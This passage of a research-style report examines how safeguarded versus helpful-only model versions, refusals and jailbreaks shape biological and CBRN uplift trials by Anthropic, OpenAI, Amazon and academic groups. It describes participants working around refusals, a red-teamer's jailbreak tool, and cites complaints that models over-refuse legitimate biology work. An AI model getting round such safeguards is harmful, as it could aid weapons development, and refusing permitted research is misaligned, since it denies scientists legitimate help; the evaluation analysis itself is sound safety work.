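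As with Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes no control arm for this trial. It included one in a parallel chemical trial, where seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet. In the biological trial, the estimates of uplift came from the teams' own reports and from graders who applied a rubric. A team's estimate of how much a tool helped is weaker evidence than a comparison with teams that didn't have it.

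The strongest evidence came from a different exercise, which used a different version of the model. Anthropic asked six biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. After 16 hours, two of the three non-specialist teams had beaten all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

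Participants in this exercise used the final Mythos 5. A helpful-only version was unnecessary because the model had little reason to refuse to help protect a crop. A harmless proxy task therefore lets researchers test the finished model instead of an earlier relative of it. The drawback is that the result then has to carry over from crop protection to weapons.

Every team in the crop exercise had the model, so it was not an uplift trial in the usual sense. It compared specialists with non-specialists and found that the specialists' advantage had disappeared. With three teams on each side, one unusually good or bad team could have changed the order. The figure of 40 to 95 days is also the graders' estimate, not a measurement of people working without AI.

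Even so, Anthropic called it the strongest single signal that Mythos 5 might be close to CB-2. By then the threshold had become more specific, requiring that a model be able to replace the very few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to recruit. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell short because it was weak at producing new ideas and recovering from serious errors, but called the judgement much less clear than for earlier models.

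This explains how Anthropic could issue its warning and still place the model below the threshold. Mythos 5 might help a state programme that already employs experts work faster, and might make it more likely to succeed, without replacing any of those experts. That would be significant uplift, but not the kind that defines CB-2. The warning is based on expert testing with the earlier helpful-only version, the crop exercise with the final version, and automated tests, not on an uplift ratio from a biological trial.

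Because of the assessment, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with the classifiers that send advanced biology questions to a weaker model. Crop teams using Fable 5 might therefore have got much of their help from the weaker model.

Anthropic thought that a determined, highly sophisticated state attacker could have a significant chance of obtaining the unsafeguarded model, for example by stealing its weights, but did not believe such attackers were prioritizing this. The warning about well-resourced actors therefore concerns a version that Anthropic does not offer to the public but that the most capable attackers might be able to obtain.

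### Mythos 5.1 and the missing trial

In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, Anthropic gives conflicting accounts of which version it tested. It first says that all the catastrophic risk evaluations used the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1, but a few pages later it says that participants in the biological and chemical tests generally used an earlier helpful-only snapshot. The second account is more likely to be right, because Anthropic then discusses how that snapshot's weaknesses might have affected the expert testing.

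Anthropic lists uplift trials among its methods for Mythos 5.1 and mentions them again in its conclusions, but it reports no separate result from one. The scenario trial is also no longer in the table of evaluations. The same document describes a policy that lets Anthropic skip trials for models that do not advance the frontier of capability, since the results would be unlikely to change the risk assessment. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 would presumably qualify, because Anthropic described Sonnet 5 as no advance on its most capable models and Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Fable 5. It is less clear whether Mythos 5.1 qualifies, because Anthropic presented it as its most capable model but found only modest gains in biology.

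The crop exercise ran again, with five biologists instead of six. This time the two specialist teams scored slightly higher than the three non-specialist teams, although graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best non-specialist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic does not say whether these teams used the final model, as the Mythos 5 teams had, or the helpful-only snapshot.

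Biology experts who had tested both models rated Mythos 5.1 as no more helpful than Mythos 5, and sometimes as less helpful. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2 and gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Seven of the nine participants who rated the crop task thought it would have been impossible without the model, but Anthropic does not describe any team that attempted it without one.

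## Which version did OpenAI, Amazon and other developers use?

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) reports a trial in which some participants had a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse and others had the standard version. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned the members of each group to use either the internet alone or the internet plus GPT-4.

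OpenAI randomly assigned participants to work with or without a model, but gave biologists and students different versions. Every biologist in the AI arm used a research-only GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, and every student in the AI arm used the standard GPT-4, which could refuse. OpenAI used the research-only version to see the model's full capabilities. Few of the biologists used chatbots regularly, and with this version they didn't need to know any jailbreaks. For security, OpenAI allowed only the vetted biologists to use it, at a secure site where staff watched their screens and confiscated their phones.

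Participants had up to five hours for five tasks, which covered the stages of a biological attack from idea to release. Each task concerned a different biological agent, so that nobody would learn a complete route to one weapon. Specialists at the consultancy Gryphon Scientific designed the tasks and scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing which participants had used a model.

Biologists with the research version scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than biologists with only the internet. Students with the standard version scored 0.25 points higher for accuracy and 0.41 points higher for completeness than students with only the internet. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, although it noted that a single test of total accuracy would have been significant. OpenAI concluded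 that GPT-4 provided at most a mild uplift.

### Why the two groups cannot test the safeguards

The biologists gained about three and a half times as much accuracy as the students. If their gain were H − C and the students' gain were S − C, refusals would have removed 72% of the uplift. But H and S have to come from similar people, and the biologists had doctorates as well as the unrestricted research model. OpenAI had no biologists using the standard model and no students using the research model, so it could not separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the version.

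Expertise alone could explain the gap, because the biologists asked the model more detailed questions. The research version also differed from the standard one in ways unrelated to refusals. It wrote longer lists (18 items instead of 10 in one example), gave more statistics and was more willing to cite sources, some of which it invented. A rubric that awards points for detail could favour such answers even when neither version refused. With only 25 people in each arm, some of the gap may also be due to chance.

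OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the groups. The students in its trial were more educated and experienced than it had expected, with a median age of 25, so they did not represent typical undergraduates. OpenAI also warned that the public might not get the same uplift as the biologists, because public versions of GPT-4 had additional safeguards.

It is unclear how much more often the students met refusals than the biologists did. A keyword search found signs of a refusal in 30 student conversations, about 10% of the total, and in 3 of the biologists' conversations, a tenfold difference. When OpenAI had GPT-4 look for refusals and errors instead, it found them in 28 student responses and 17 responses from biologists, less than a twofold difference. Both counts include some technical faults that looked like refusals.

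Counting refusals also misses the effort people make to avoid them. OpenAI observed that students spent a "non-trivial amount of time" trying to work around the safeguards. This probably didn't stop many of them from finishing, since the median student took just over three of the five hours allowed and only two of the 100 participants ran out of time. But the effort may have made their answers worse or left them with less patience for the next question.

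### A better design without published numbers

OpenAI corrected the design in its next trial, which tested a newer model, GPT-4o. It randomly assigned each expert and novice to use the internet, the public GPT-4o, or a research-only GPT-4o specially trained not to refuse. Comparing the two GPT-4o groups among only the novices or only the experts would isolate the effect of the version.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, published in August 2024, shows the pass rates only in a plot. OpenAI did not discuss the gap between the versions. It also did not state how many people took part, so readers cannot tell how precise the results are. It rated the model's biological risk as low.

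*OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (2024), written by an employee of the funder Open Philanthropy in a personal capacity, roughly estimates that novices in OpenAI's tests scored 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o, and that experts scored 30–50% with the internet. At the midpoints, the novices' uplift ratio would be 2.4. The estimate does not distinguish the public model from the research-only one, so it could describe either H or S.

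### OpenAI's pre-mitigation and post-mitigation labels

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* of September 2024, which covers the early models o1-preview and o1-mini, defines a "pre-mitigation" model as a research model without the additional safety training that OpenAI gives its public models, and a "post-mitigation" model as one with that training. Because these definitions cover only training, post-mitigation results may not reflect the classifiers and account monitoring that public users encounter.

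The difference between the pre-mitigation and post-mitigation versions explains some gaps in OpenAI's results. OpenAI asked 44 biologists to compare the models' answers to questions about biological threats with answers from human experts. The biologists preferred the pre-mitigation o1-preview for accuracy 72% of the time. OpenAI published no overall figure for the post-mitigation version because it consistently refused at certain stages. On a published test of laboratory troubleshooting, which is unlikely to trigger refusals, the two versions scored 74.5% and 73.1%.

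Six biologists also used the pre-mitigation o1-preview for a week to answer questions of the same kind. All six found it significantly more useful than the internet alone, and two said it gave them information they would not have found online. OpenAI introduced the exercise as a test of how well experts perform with and without a model, but it described no control arm and gave no scores, so readers have only the biologists' opinions and cannot calculate uplift.

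OpenAI repeated the exercise with the finished o1, again with six biologists and very similar results. It is less clear from the *o1 System Card* (December 2024) which version these biologists used. OpenAI called the model simply "o1", which under its own convention means the post-mitigation version. But post-mitigation models still consistently refused some stages of the expert comparisons, so it is a little surprising that all six biologists found such a model significantly useful. OpenAI had also said that it aimed to test the "worst known case" for pre-mitigation risk. It may have used the post-mitigation model, as the convention implies, or it may have used the pre-mitigation model and left out the label.

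OpenAI's internal advisory group rated the pre-mitigation models as medium risk, then gave the post-mitigation models the same rating as a precaution. Refusals therefore did not lower the models' risk rating, even though refusals had made one of the biological comparisons impossible to summarise.

OpenAI still used the labels "pre-mitigation" and "post-mitigation" in early 2025. The *o3-mini System Card* gives the medium rating to "o3-mini (Pre-Mitigation)", and the *Deep research System Card* uses both labels in a table about a different kind of attack. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the framework behind the ratings with the version that calls for testing capabilities on a model that almost never refuses.

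By July 2026, OpenAI was dealing with refusals in another way, by reporting a second score alongside the ordinary one that counts every refusal as a correct answer. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) does this for a multiple-choice test of practical knowledge about biological threats, on which the models sometimes refused to answer. The second score reached 84.1% for one model in the family, above OpenAI's warning level of 80%. This score is an upper limit, since the model would presumably have got some of those questions wrong. The method works for a benchmark but not for a trial with people, because nobody knows what a participant would have written after receiving the answer that the model withheld.

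OpenAI still has model versions that don't refuse requests. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers the launch candidate for the largest GPT-5.6 model and a "railfree" (helpful-only) version of it. SecureBio ran benchmarks on both versions and did not recruit participants.

Trials with people have almost disappeared from these reports. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI refers to "previous wet-lab uplift studies", meaning trials in a real laboratory, but does not say who took part, which version they used or what the results were. As a precaution, it treats all three GPT-5.6 models as highly capable in biology, and it says further laboratory trials may change that conclusion. The version used in those trials will matter a great deal, because the rating concerns what the models can do without safeguards.

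### Amazon's trial in four weapon domains

Amazon published a much larger trial in July 2026 but did not state whether the model could refuse. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, had 527 non-experts plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Most of the researchers worked at Amazon, and the others at the consultancy Nemesys Insights. They tested an unnamed model before its release and called it "FarSite" so that participants would not know which company had made it.

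Each domain had three groups of 35 to 49 people. One group planned an attack with the model from the start, and another planned with only the internet. A third group spent the first day planning with only the internet and the second day improving the same plans with the model. Each plan's scores were based on four to six expert ratings, and the experts did not know which plans had involved the model.

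An improvement counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least a tenth of the scale, or ten percentage points on an estimate of the plan's chance of success. It also had to appear both in the plans people wrote with the model and in the plans they revised with it. Only the radiological domain met this standard. The model produced no material uplift in the biological or nuclear domains, and in the chemical domain it improved only the operational side of revised plans.

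Some of the improvement in the revised plans may have come from extra time rather than from the model. The third group had four more hours to work on its plans, and no group spent a second day working without the model. Because extra time would tend to exaggerate the model's effect, the lack of material uplift in biology is more convincing and the radiological uplift is somewhat less convincing. However, the radiological uplift was clearest in plans that people wrote with the model from the beginning, which extra time cannot explain.

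Gupta and colleagues also compared the experts' estimates of success with the record of real plots. In the radiological domain, the experts gave model-assisted plans an average 23% chance of delivering the weapon, above the threshold of 7%. Chemical plans had an 11% chance, which would have passed the radiological threshold but fell short of the chemical threshold of 55%. The thresholds are based on how often past plotters managed to use a weapon at all, so a pass does not mean that the model caused the success.

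Before releasing the model more widely, Amazon updated its content moderation and trained the model on examples aimed at the kinds of help that had produced the radiological uplift. In a retest under the same framework, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

That is encouraging, but Gupta and colleagues published neither the retest's scores nor the number of participants. A model can also pass while providing some uplift, if the uplift is too small or too uncertain to count. A domain that stood out in the first round also tends to score lower in the second even if nothing changes, because part of an unusually high result is often luck.

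### What Amazon leaves uncertain

The second result is a post-mitigation estimate, because the model was retested after mitigation. The first may be a pre-mitigation estimate, or the model may already have had refusal training and perhaps filters. Both are possible for a "pre-release" model, because a developer can train a model to refuse long before releasing it.

Two earlier Amazon reports suggest that some safeguards were in place. In *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) described a trial by Nemesys Insights with nearly 800 participants. This trial also found meaningful uplift only in the radiological domain, and Amazon again responded with stronger safeguards. Krishna and colleagues wrote that the results in the other three domains confirmed that Amazon's "existing safety systems" were effective, which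 the results could not have shown if those systems had been off. This may well be the same trial, but Amazon has not said so, and the numbers of participants differ.

The previous year, Amazon had also tested a model that refused some questions. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025), three experts scored the model's answers to 120 questions about biology. The model refused 17% outright and partly deflected another 18%. It answered the remaining 78, including 44 that the experts thought it definitely should not have answered. This was not an uplift trial, but it shows that Amazon did not always remove refusals before a biological assessment.

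However, some evidence suggests that participants used a less protected version of the model. Gupta and colleagues warn readers not to take their results as a description of the deployed model or as a sign that the model is available without safeguards, and this warning would be most useful if participants had used such a version. Experts also judged that the model's instruction reached expert level in 69% of the chemical plans, which would be difficult for a model that usually refused. The figure for biology was only 19%, which either refusals or weaker knowledge could explain.

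The model probably had at least some refusal training, but this is a guess. Counting the refusals by domain in the trial's 27,766 prompts and responses would do much to settle the question.

The meaning of the biological result depends on whether the model could refuse requests. If it could not, novices with a helpful-only model did not do materially better than novices with only the internet, so the model itself gave them little extra help with biological attacks. If it could refuse, the trial shows only that novices with a safeguarded model did about as well as those with only the internet, and novices with a helpful-only version might have done much better.

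It also changes what the radiological result means. If the model had refusals and still produced material uplift, its safeguards were failing in that domain, and H was probably higher than the trial's result. The retest would then measure only the effect of the additional safeguards. If the model was helpful-only, comparing the two rounds would show the effect of all the safeguards together.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

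In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute looked for human uplift trials at seven companies and credited only Anthropic with one, a trial of weapon acquisition plans that used a model with its safeguards removed. It listed none for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's trials of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, unless the survey counted only recent models.

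A year later, Gupta and colleagues compiled a list of studies with human participants from 2023 to 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon are the only developers on it with studies of their own. The list omits OpenAI's GPT-4o trial and Anthropic's trials from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, so it may also omit studies by other companies. Meta, for instance, said in 2025 that it had assessed whether its Llama 4 models would help malicious actors with chemical and biological weapons, but it did not publish participant numbers or a result.

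Outside researchers fill part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro among the models they gave to novices, but we can learn little about Gemini alone from their mixed results. A trial with a helpful-only version would be especially informative in the case of Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, which have all published the weights of major models.

| Developer and model | Date | Version stated | Participants | Result |
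|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | January 2024 | Research-only for biologists, standard for students | 50 biologists, 50 students | Accuracy up 0.88 and 0.25 points out of 10; not significant |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o | August 2024 | Public and research-only, assigned at random | Experts and novices, number not stated | Plot only; risk rated low |
| OpenAI, o1-preview | September 2024 | Pre-mitigation | 6 biologists, no control arm described | All found it useful |
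| OpenAI, o1 | December 2024 | Post-mitigation, by convention only | 6 biologists, no control arm described | All found it useful |
| Amazon, Nova 2.0 Lite | January 2026 | Not stated | Nearly 800 | Meaningful uplift for radiological weapons only |
| OpenAI, earlier laboratory trials | Mentioned July 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Amazon, "FarSite" | July 2026 | Not stated | 527 | Material uplift for radiological weapons only; below thresholds on retest |
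| Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Zhipu AI | To July 2026 | – | No trial in either list | – |

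## How do refusals and workarounds affect trials that use public models?

A refusal does not always lower a participant's score. In the sourdough trial, a participant whose model refuses to explain how to keep a starter alive can respond in several ways, and each affects the result differently.

| What the participant does next | Effect on the score | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rewords the question until the model answers | Falls only if time runs out | The safeguards seem to have done nothing |
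| Asks a different model | Barely changes if the second model is as good | The first model's safeguards worked, but the score doesn't show it |
| Searches the internet | Moves towards the control arm's score | The refusal looks like a gap in the model's knowledge |
| Gives up on the question | Falls, possibly below the control arm's score | A real attacker might have kept going |
| Accepts a vaguer answer | Falls by the value of the missing detail | Graders may blame the participant or the model's knowledge |

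Measured uplift tends to fall when participants respond to a refusal by searching the internet, giving up or accepting a vaguer answer. Rewording the request or switching models tends to hide the safeguards' effect, because the participant gets the answer anyway.

These responses also take time, which matters less in a longer trial. Suppose each sourdough question takes an hour with a helpful-only model and an hour and a half with the public one, because the participant has to reword it. In eight hours, a participant can finish eight questions with the helpful-only model and five with the public one. If the trial has only five questions, participants can finish them all with either model, so the safeguards appear to have no effect.

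As with Amazon's biological result, a finding of no uplift may mean that the model refused to help or that it had no useful help to give. Researchers can tell which by giving some participants a helpful-only version, as a few trials have done. Otherwise, they need to count the refusals in the chat logs and check what participants did after each one.

How hard participants try to get around refusals also depends on their motives. Zhang and colleagues argue that refusals are easy to recognise and so may prompt determined users to look for another route. But most people who did the written tasks in their trial were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for good answers. They could also end a task if they had made no real progress since the last half-hourly check. They had less reason to work around a refusal than an attacker would have, so a trial like this may overstate how well refusals work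 against attackers.

### Large uplift from commercial models

Even so, Zhang and colleagues reported large uplift in February 2026 from commercial models that participants could combine as they liked. The trial had 57 participants, all novices in biology. Ten of them, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program in Python. Each typically did one long task, either with models or without.

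Participants in the AI arm used a single tool that gave access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several other models. The organisers added Claude Opus 4 about halfway through. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled a third of all messages, more than any other model.

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure appears to be an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer rather than the share of correct answers. The share was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, so novices with models were closer to 3.5 times as accurate.

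Novices with models did better than the control arm on seven of the eight sets of tasks. Their mean score on a virology troubleshooting test was 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for the control arm. On a test about human pathogens, the scores were 41.3% and 10.4%. The models provided a lot of uplift despite any safeguards they had.

Nobody in the trial had a helpful-only model, so how much uplift the safeguards removed is unknown. Models working alone often outscored the novices, but this is weak evidence that refusals held the novices back, since those models could refuse too. More likely, the novices didn't use the models very well.

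The exception was the task with the clearest potential for misuse, which asked participants to plan the construction of a novel biological agent. It was the only task that allowed the full 13 hours, while most of the others allowed an hour and a half per question. On this task, participants with models averaged 53.4% and those without averaged 58.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

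Refusals might have contributed to this result. When Zhang and colleagues gave the task to four models without a human user, two refused most or all of the prompts. But participants could switch to a model that refused less often, and the organisers had given everyone the published paper the task was based on. Zhang and colleagues think the paper explains the missing uplift, because it replaced a difficult search with reading that people could do without AI. Only about 15 people did the task, so the trial could also have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

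### What the 89.6% figure measures

Zhang and colleagues also state that 89.6% of participants with access to models reported little difficulty getting dual-use information (information with both legitimate and harmful uses) despite the safeguards. This figure seems to come from a survey question, but the published list of questions does not include one about safeguards.

After each task, participants wrote at least a paragraph about how it had gone. The suggested topics for the AI arm included moments when a model had been unhelpful, misleading or frustrating. A language model read and labelled the notes. One label, "jailbreak difficulty", was for participants who described struggling with refusals or safety filters. It applied to 10.4% of the AI arm, and the 89.6% figure is the share who did not receive it.

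Participants counted as having had no difficulty with the safeguards include people who got around them easily, people who never met a refusal, and people who met one and didn't write about it. Someone who asked only harmless questions, such as what a pipette is for, would be counted in this group.

The denominator of the percentage is also unclear. The figures for the AI arm correspond to whole numbers out of 77, but only 57 people took part in the entire trial. Some people probably count more than once, perhaps because they worked on several sets of tasks.

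Another label, "LLM refusal", may refer to something other than a model refusing a request, such as participants declining to use a model. The published definitions don't include it, and it applied to 24.7% of the AI arm and 22.1% of the control arm, which had no model that could refuse.

The published figure from Zhang and colleagues relies on the notes, but the chat logs would be much better evidence. The tool recorded every prompt except those sent to Gemini's Deep Research feature, so the researchers could use the logs to count how often models refused and how often participants then switched to another model.

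Thinking A.I.des' *Novice Uplift?*, a newsletter post drafted with AI help, objects that most of the tasks were too harmless to trigger safeguards, so a lack of complaints is unsurprising. The objection is plausible for general biology questions but less so for the virology and pathogen tests, because Anthropic's classifiers blocked most of a published virology test. However, only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, the model Anthropic had released with those classifiers.

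The 89.6% figure shows that the safeguards seldom caused participants enough trouble for them to mention it, which is meaningful given that they had no training in biology. But it does not show that 89.6% of them defeated a safeguard.

### Which safeguards were active in the laboratory trial?

Hong and colleagues ran the laboratory trial at the research nonprofit Active Site. The AI arm used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that had no safety classifiers. In that arm, 5.2% of participants completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the control arm.

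The public version of Claude Opus 4 already had classifiers when the trial began in late June 2025, so someone must have relaxed the model's safeguards for the trial. Hong and colleagues thank staff at all three developers for help with the study's design and operations, so the developers may have arranged this.

The models in the trial by Hong and colleagues probably still had their refusal training, because the paper uses the models' ordinary commercial names and does not describe any helpful-only versions. Hong and colleagues also do not report how often the models refused, although they kept chat logs and the average participant in the AI arm sent 23 prompts a day.

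Refusals were probably rare in Hong and colleagues' trial, because the tasks were harmless. Participants grew a standard line of human cells, assembled DNA in a harmless strain of bacteria and produced a harmless virus carrying a gene for green fluorescent protein. The researchers chose materials that did not combine into anything dangerous. Most participants were undergraduates, and a question such as why their cells kept dying would have sounded like an ordinary undergraduate question.

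The results also suggest that refusals were rare. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | AI arm | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the AI arm did better than the control arm on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. When the last four tasks were divided into 22 steps, more people in the AI arm than in the control arm reached each step except the final step of DNA assembly. The AI arm also requested its first materials for DNA assembly sooner, whereas frequent refusals would more likely have slowed participants down at the start.

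The AI arm also did not report more frustration than the control arm. This is only weak evidence, because a model can spare participants some frustrations while causing others.

### Does the null result need refusals to explain it?

Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% of the control arm did. Refusals cannot explain this shortfall, because participants in that arm had no models. The work was much harder for novices than the researchers had expected.

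Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect but is compatible with a moderate one.

The participants' skill with AI is another possible explanation. METR (2026), in a commentary by one of the people who ran the trial, explains that these studies measure the combination of a model's ability and people's ability to use it. For example, two in five people in the AI arm never uploaded an image, although a photograph of the cells might have helped a model diagnose a problem. They would have missed any such help even if the model had never refused.

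*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, provides more direct evidence. It compares the AI arm's chat transcripts with its laboratory records, concentrating on the DNA assembly task. Before starting lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set of 17 and a suitable method for joining them. They could do this entirely on a computer, so it should have suited a language model well.

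In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI arm who requested materials requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right.

Rodriguez and colleagues checked which pieces people had used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven people had used a wrong combination, and another four had the right pieces but used the wrong method. The remaining 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the practical work may therefore have been as high as 41%, about twice the 21% that the original count implied.

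Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice, especially in response to poorly written prompts. Hong and colleagues had also reported that models frequently produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. These errors are a different problem from refusals. More than half of the people who requested materials worked from a plan that could not succeed, so a lack of answers was not their main problem.

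Refusals could still have affected the results. Seventeen people in the AI arm never requested materials for this task, and some of them may have given up after a refusal. Others may have stopped attending, since 13 people in the AI arm missed too many sessions or left early. One model could also have refused a participant's request before another gave bad advice. In that case, the recount would show only the wrong choice of DNA, so someone still needs to count the refusals in the transcripts.

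Even without that count, refusals are a poor explanation for the overall result, because the tasks were harmless, the AI arm started the DNA work sooner, and the control arm also struggled. Bad advice better explains the failures in DNA assembly, where the AI arm did about as well as the control arm. The model's advice seems to have been about as useful as what the control arm could find online.

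A helpful-only version would probably have made little difference, because removing refusals does not correct wrong answers. A newer model might make more difference, since Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the important mistakes. They expect that future trials could find greater uplift.

### Two smaller studies

Refusals were a possible explanation for a null result even before these trials. In a 2024 study, Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND had 15 teams plan biological attacks, some with a language model and some with only the internet. They found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' plans. Hong and colleagues count this study among those limited to written planning and finding information.

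A small laboratory pilot had a result more favorable to the model, but far from conclusive. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Their task was to make bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin.

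Three people with ChatGPT finished on their first attempt, compared with one in the control arm. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people with ChatGPT had finished. Romero-Severson and colleagues give the control arm's total as three, but the successes they describe add up to two.

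It is unclear which version of o1 the participants had. Los Alamos National Laboratory, in what appears to be an account of the same pilot, credits OpenAI with providing the models, but Romero-Severson and colleagues call the model only "ChatGPT o1". Experts helped participants who got stuck, for instance by suggesting how to word another prompt, which would have reduced the effect of any refusals.

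The reported difficulties had little to do with safeguards. In early tests, a version of ChatGPT that could use video and audio kept telling volunteers to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. The o1 model solved this problem, but participants complained that its answers were so detailed that reading them slowed the work down.

### How harmless tasks hide the safeguards

Both laboratory studies used harmless tasks to protect participants and others. The choice of task also affects which version of a model participants effectively have.

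Suppose the developer that fears sourdough decides that a baking trial would be too dangerous and asks participants to make yoghurt instead. Yoghurt may be a reasonable test of the same skills, because it also requires people to keep a live culture at the right temperature. But the developer trained its model to refuse questions about sourdough, not yoghurt, so a participant with the public model gets almost the same help as one with the helpful-only model.

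On the yoghurt task, S is therefore close to H, so the trial gives roughly a pre-mitigation estimate even though participants used the public model. If yoghurt is a good proxy for sourdough, the result shows roughly how much an unsafeguarded model would help a baker make sourdough. It would overestimate how much the public model would help, because the safeguards would take effect once somebody mentioned a starter.

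This can help outside researchers who cannot get a helpful-only model. Hong and colleagues' result is probably closer to a pre-mitigation estimate for mid-2025 models than readers might expect from a trial of commercial models. For the same reason, it is poor evidence about whether those models' safeguards would have stopped an attacker who asked for help with a dangerous virus.

Zhang and colleagues' average is harder to interpret because their tasks ranged from general biology questions to the design of a novel biological agent. The public models may have behaved almost like helpful-only ones on some tasks, while some models refused repeatedly on others. Publishing the refusal rate for each set of tasks would show where safeguards could have affected the scores.

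However, models sometimes refuse harmless tasks. The biology software company LatchBio tests how models handle legitimate and risky biological requests. Its *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* says that refusals disrupt legitimate work, and quotes a bioengineer whose daily experience with leading models in May 2026 was "one of frustration". LatchBio has a commercial interest in fewer refusals, but Anthropic's August 2026 update to Claude Fable 5 suggests that the complaint has some merit.

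Changes in safeguards could distort comparisons over time. If researchers repeated the Active Site trial with a public model from 2026, participants might encounter refusals or weaker substitute models that the 2025 participants did not. The newer model could then seem less useful even if its own advice about DNA assembly were much better.

Researchers can check whether safeguards are likely to affect a trial's results by running a small pilot before recruiting all the participants. They can send the pilot's prompts to both the public and helpful-only versions and compare refusal rates and answer quality. If the two versions are nearly the same on both measures, the choice between them should matter little for that task. Researchers with only the public model can still count its refusals, which would at least show whether the safeguards had been triggered.

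## What happened when the versions were compared directly?

In May 2025, Anthropic published preliminary results from a trial in which one group had a helpful-only model, another had a safeguarded model and a third had only the internet. OpenAI had used a similar three-group design for GPT-4o but had published its pass rates only in a plot. Anthropic also gave no scores in its written account, but it said which groups differed.

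The 24 participants had STEM backgrounds but no experience in biology. They had up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search tools, eight had a helpful-only model, and eight had a safeguarded model and a tool that applied a jailbreak for them. An expert red teamer had developed the jailbreak, so these participants needed no skill at getting around safeguards. People with long experience in biosecurity graded the plans against a rubric prepared in advance.

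The helpful-only group scored significantly higher than both other groups. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet group, with no statistically significant difference. Anthropic concluded that this jailbreak significantly degraded the model's capabilities, but warned against assuming that all jailbreaks do.

Everyone in the safeguarded group received a jailbreak, so their mean score, J, is not quite S, the score of people using the ordinary public product. The earlier sourdough calculation assumed that J equalled H, meaning that anyone who got past the safeguards would do as well as someone with the helpful-only model. That was too pessimistic for this jailbreak. If J were 0.45 instead of 0.60, and a tenth of malicious users had the jailbreak, the overall uplift ratio would be 1.26 instead of 1.32.

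The result also matters for trials meant to measure a model's best performance. *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests that such a trial may need to give participants either a model without safeguards or help with jailbreaking. These two approaches gave clearly different results in Anthropic's trial, and a team that had used only the jailbreak would have concluded that the model provided little or no uplift.

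### How large an effect could the trial have missed?

With eight people in each group, "no significant difference" is a weak finding. Anthropic's text does not state how much scores varied within each group, so estimating the trial's precision requires an assumption. In its weapon acquisition trial of the same month, Anthropic reported a spread of 13 percentage points for Claude Opus 4. Suppose that this was a standard deviation, and that scores in the virus trial varied by the same amount. The 95% margin on the difference between two groups is then:

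margin = 2.14 × 13 × √(1/8 + 1/8) ≈ 14 percentage points

The 2.14 is the standard multiplier for two groups of this size. Even if the jailbreak and internet groups had the same average, the true effect of the jailbroken model could be anywhere from a 14-point loss to a 14-point gain. If the reported 13 points was a confidence interval instead, individual scores varied more, and the margin would be roughly 17 to 20 points.

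The next table uses the first assumption to show how often a trial of this size would detect a real gain.

| True gain over the internet group | Comparable result | Chance of a significant difference |
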